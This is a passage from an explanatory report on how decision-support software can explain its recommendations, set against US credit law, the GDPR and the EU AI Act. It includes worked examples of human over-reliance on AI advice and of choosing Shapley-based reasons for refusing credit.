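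Cau and Spano also report that participants in that experiment who enjoy effortful thinking generally did better than the others, who found the task more demanding. At a call centre, an extra 20 seconds on each of 50 recommendations would add up to about 17 minutes a day. The company could save most of that time by asking only when the top two actions are close, or on a random sample of cases.

Miller, whose work on contrastive explanation came up earlier, proposed a more radical change in 2023. In his "evaluative" approach, the software does not recommend anything. It gives evidence for and against each option the person is considering and leaves the choice to them. For the customer worth $400, the screen might show:

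| Action | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Call | About four more customers in 100 stay | The trial is also consistent with no benefit |
| Discount | About six more in 100 stay | It costs $60, and 80 in 100 would stay anyway |
| No contact | It costs nothing | The company may lose a few customers it could have kept |

Bansal and colleagues tested something close to this, although their participants still saw a recommendation. When the AI's confidence was low, one version highlighted the evidence for its second choice as well as its first. People then became less likely to agree with the AI, as the researchers had hoped, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Participants who doubted the AI's answer still had to find the right one themselves. Similarly, an agent could reject a recommended call and then make a poor choice of their own, such as offering an expensive discount.

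A third approach is to make the recommendation cheap to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with an AI's help, and found that explanations could reduce over-reliance when they made checking the AI's route much easier than solving the maze. The agent faces a similar calculation:

Value of a check = chance that the recommendation is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided

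If 15 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a check catches 60 per cent of those, and each mistake costs $12, checking a recommendation saves an average of $1.08. That covers just over two minutes of work by an agent paid $30 an hour. If checking takes ten minutes, she has good reason to skip it, and telling her to be more careful won't change that.

The phone company can make some checks almost effortless. A rationale that mentions three complaints can link to them, and a rationale based on a contact rule can show the rule. But the agent also has to know what a mistake would look like. Clinicians in a study by Jabbour and colleagues could see at a glance that a model was relying on the wrong thing, but seeing this did not help them.

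Some claims are also hard to check. A person can check a maze route by following it to the exit, but an agent who reads a customer's three complaints confirms only that the customer complained, not that a call would persuade the customer to stay. The closest evidence available to the agent is the result of the company's trial, which the agent has to take on trust.

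## When the law requires reasons

A phone company can usually decide whether to tell customers why it called them or offered them a discount. It has less freedom when a decision could do someone serious harm. In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about certain automated decisions, and the AI Act adds a right to an explanation.

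### Which recommendations trigger a duty

The US duty applies when a lender refuses credit, refuses to increase existing credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to it. The GDPR's duty applies when a decision is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting with no human involvement. A retention call or a coupon rarely has effects that significant.

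| What happens | US credit law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommends a retention call or a discount | No duty | Usually no duty |
| A bank leaves someone out of a mailing about a credit card | No duty, because she has not applied | Usually no duty |
| Software refuses a loan application | Duty | Duty |
| A loan officer confirms every refusal the software recommends | Duty | Probably a duty |
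| A loan officer weighs the score against other evidence, then refuses | Duty | Probably no duty |

If software alone decided which customers in debt could have a repayment plan, the company might have to explain the decision to them, even though the system treats the plan as just another marketing offer.

In the US, a lender must give reasons whether a person or a program made the decision, but the reasons may differ if a person was involved. If a loan officer refuses an application because the applicant's employer has just closed, a notice that lists the model's top factors would give the wrong reasons.

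In the EU, the duty applies to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a person's involvement can determine whether it exists. But a company is unlikely to avoid the duty by having an employee click "confirm" on each refusal, because of the 2023 SCHUFA ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the Court held a credit score to be an automated decision in itself if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

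That case concerned a credit agency and a separate firm, so applying it to an employee who confirms her own company's recommendations is an inference, though a natural one. The ruling sets no minimum rate at which staff must disagree with the software. A company's claim that its staff really decide would be easier to support if its decision records showed that they sometimes overturn a refusal.

### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

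Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The CJEU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

A mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally. According to the Vienna court that heard the case, this information suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had found the opposite.

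An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that are given the same value. The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the result it gave CK differed from the assessment that led to the refusal.

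The word "actually" means that the reasons must be faithful to how the decision was made. A plausible account of how credit scoring usually works would not meet this requirement, and neither would a language model's guess based on the customer's file.

Under the judgment, a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court allows this kind of counterfactual explanation but does not require it. Such an explanation doesn't have to be useful as advice. The data about CK included her date of birth, address and sex. Learning that she would have passed at a different address would give her nothing practical to do, but it could give her strong grounds for a complaint. That fits the Court's stated purpose for the right, which is to let people respond to an automated decision and contest it.

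Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that makes this objection must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that such a blanket exclusion is incompatible with the GDPR.

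### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

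This right does not include the word "solely", so it can apply even when a loan officer has genuinely considered the case. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Its main use may therefore be in decisions where people and software both have a real influence.

It covers only systems in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that evaluating people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. Ordinary retention offers and product recommendations are not on the list.

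It is not entirely clear when Article 86 began to apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed much of the high-risk regime, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For Annex III systems, the postponed rules apply from 2 December 2027. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The amendments don't change Article 86 or give it a new date, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

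A lender could dispute that reading in two ways. The rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so the lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with separate provisions for public authorities. A lender might therefore claim that its present credit model is exempt even after 2027. The amendments don't settle either argument. A lender that automatically refuses applications gains little from either one, because the GDPR already requires an explanation.

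### The principal reasons for refusing credit

The US duty is older and more specific. Since the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was amended in 1976, lenders have had to give applicants the "principal reasons" for an adverse decision. Shanklin and colleagues, who examine this duty in detail, quote the official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule that implements the act. It requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored by a creditor". A lender that uses a scoring system may give as reasons only factors that the system scored, and must not leave out any that was a principal reason for the decision.

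The duty has two purposes. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to state their reasons, but this deterrent works only if the stated reasons are the real ones. The notice should also help applicants see where they fell short and correct errors in their records.

The official interpretation does not require lenders to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or to use a particular method of choosing the reasons. It gives two example methods. Both pick the factors where the applicant scored furthest below an average, but one uses the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. In the following invented case, the lender needs 150 points for approval and the applicant has 100.

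| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Debt compared with income | 30 | 55 | 60 |
| Missed payments | 50 | 70 | 75 |

If the notice gives two reasons and the lender compares the applicant with those who just passed, the reasons are debt and missed payments, with shortfalls of 25 and 20 points. If the lender uses all applicants for the comparison instead, the reasons are credit history and debt, with shortfalls of 40 and 30. The lender can therefore issue either of two different notices for the same refusal, because the official interpretation accepts both methods.

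The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, published two circulars on how this duty applies to complex models. The CFPB (2022) stated that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying those reasons. In effect, a lender could not lawfully use a model to refuse credit if the lender could not explain the refusals. The CFPB (2023) stated that lenders could not tick reasons on the agency's sample form unless those reasons were accurate and specific.

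The CFPB (2025) withdrew many of its guidance documents with effect from 12 May 2025, including both circulars, which appear in its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The underlying duty remains, even for lenders that use complex algorithms, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B. Shanklin and colleagues note that a final rule in 2026 removed the regulation's "effects test", which concerned policies that are discriminatory in their results, but left the notice requirements in place.

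### How a bank might choose the reasons

Scorecards like the one above make it easy to compare factors, but a machine-learning model may combine them in complicated ways. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for choosing reasons in such cases, and the bank later filed a patent application for it. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the procedure works like this:

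1. Group related inputs into factors an applicant would understand, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
3. Use Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference score among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

For notices of a fixed length, this is the same as ranking every possible notice by the average share of the factors it names. Shanklin and colleagues show that one version of a faithfulness test produces the same ranking, then ask whether the law supports the choices behind it.

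They find good support for using a reference profile close to the line for approval, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. Such a comparison also shows the applicant more directly where she fell short. Nair and colleagues allow this choice, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every input. That profile could be far better than approval requires, which would draw attention to shortfalls that didn't matter.

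The rules permit the better reference, one near the cutoff, but do not require it. One official method compares an applicant with those who just passed, while the other uses the average of all applicants.

Deciding how to treat factors that act together is harder. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (using much of the available credit) jointly add 4 to the log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently.

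| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in the score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | **3** | 3 |
| Recent credit inquiries | **2.5** | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | **4** |
| High utilisation | 2 | **4** |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries, whose average share is 2.75. The best pair that includes utilisation is utilisation and missed payments, with an average of 2.5.

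Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose score is more than 6 above the reference. This applicant's score is 9.5 above it. Without the missed payments it would be 6.5 above, and without the inquiries it would be 7 above, so the lender would still refuse her after either change alone. With normal utilisation it would be 5.5 above, and the lender would approve her. The notice gives two true reasons, but correcting either one alone would not have changed the decision, and it omits utilisation, which would have.

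The notice can still be accurate, because the model scored both factors and both raised her predicted risk. The law does not require the lender to tell her what would reverse the decision, or even how much each factor counted. So an applicant who reads the notice as a list of things to fix is expecting more than the law requires it to provide.

Whether the notice wrongly omits a principal reason depends on what "principal" means. If principal reasons are the factors with the largest share of responsibility for the score, the Shapley ranking is reasonable because it avoids counting the joint effect twice. But if the notice is meant to help applicants find important errors, the ranking can fail, because nothing in the notice would prompt this applicant to check her utilisation if the credit bureau had recorded it incorrectly.

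Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would not always solve the problem. If either of two bad factors is enough to raise the score, as in one of the phone company's churn models, correcting only one would not change the score of an applicant who has both, so this ranking would give neither factor any weight. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the law does not settle how to treat joint effects, and that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking needs to justify it. They leave two other parts of the test for future work: what counts as agreement between the model and the notice, and how to combine the comparisons into one score.

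Their analysis also assumes that the decision depends only on the model and its threshold. A lender's next-best-action system may also take profit into account, and refuse an applicant with a moderate risk of default because the loan is too small to cover its administrative costs. A notice based only on the default model would then omit the actual reason.
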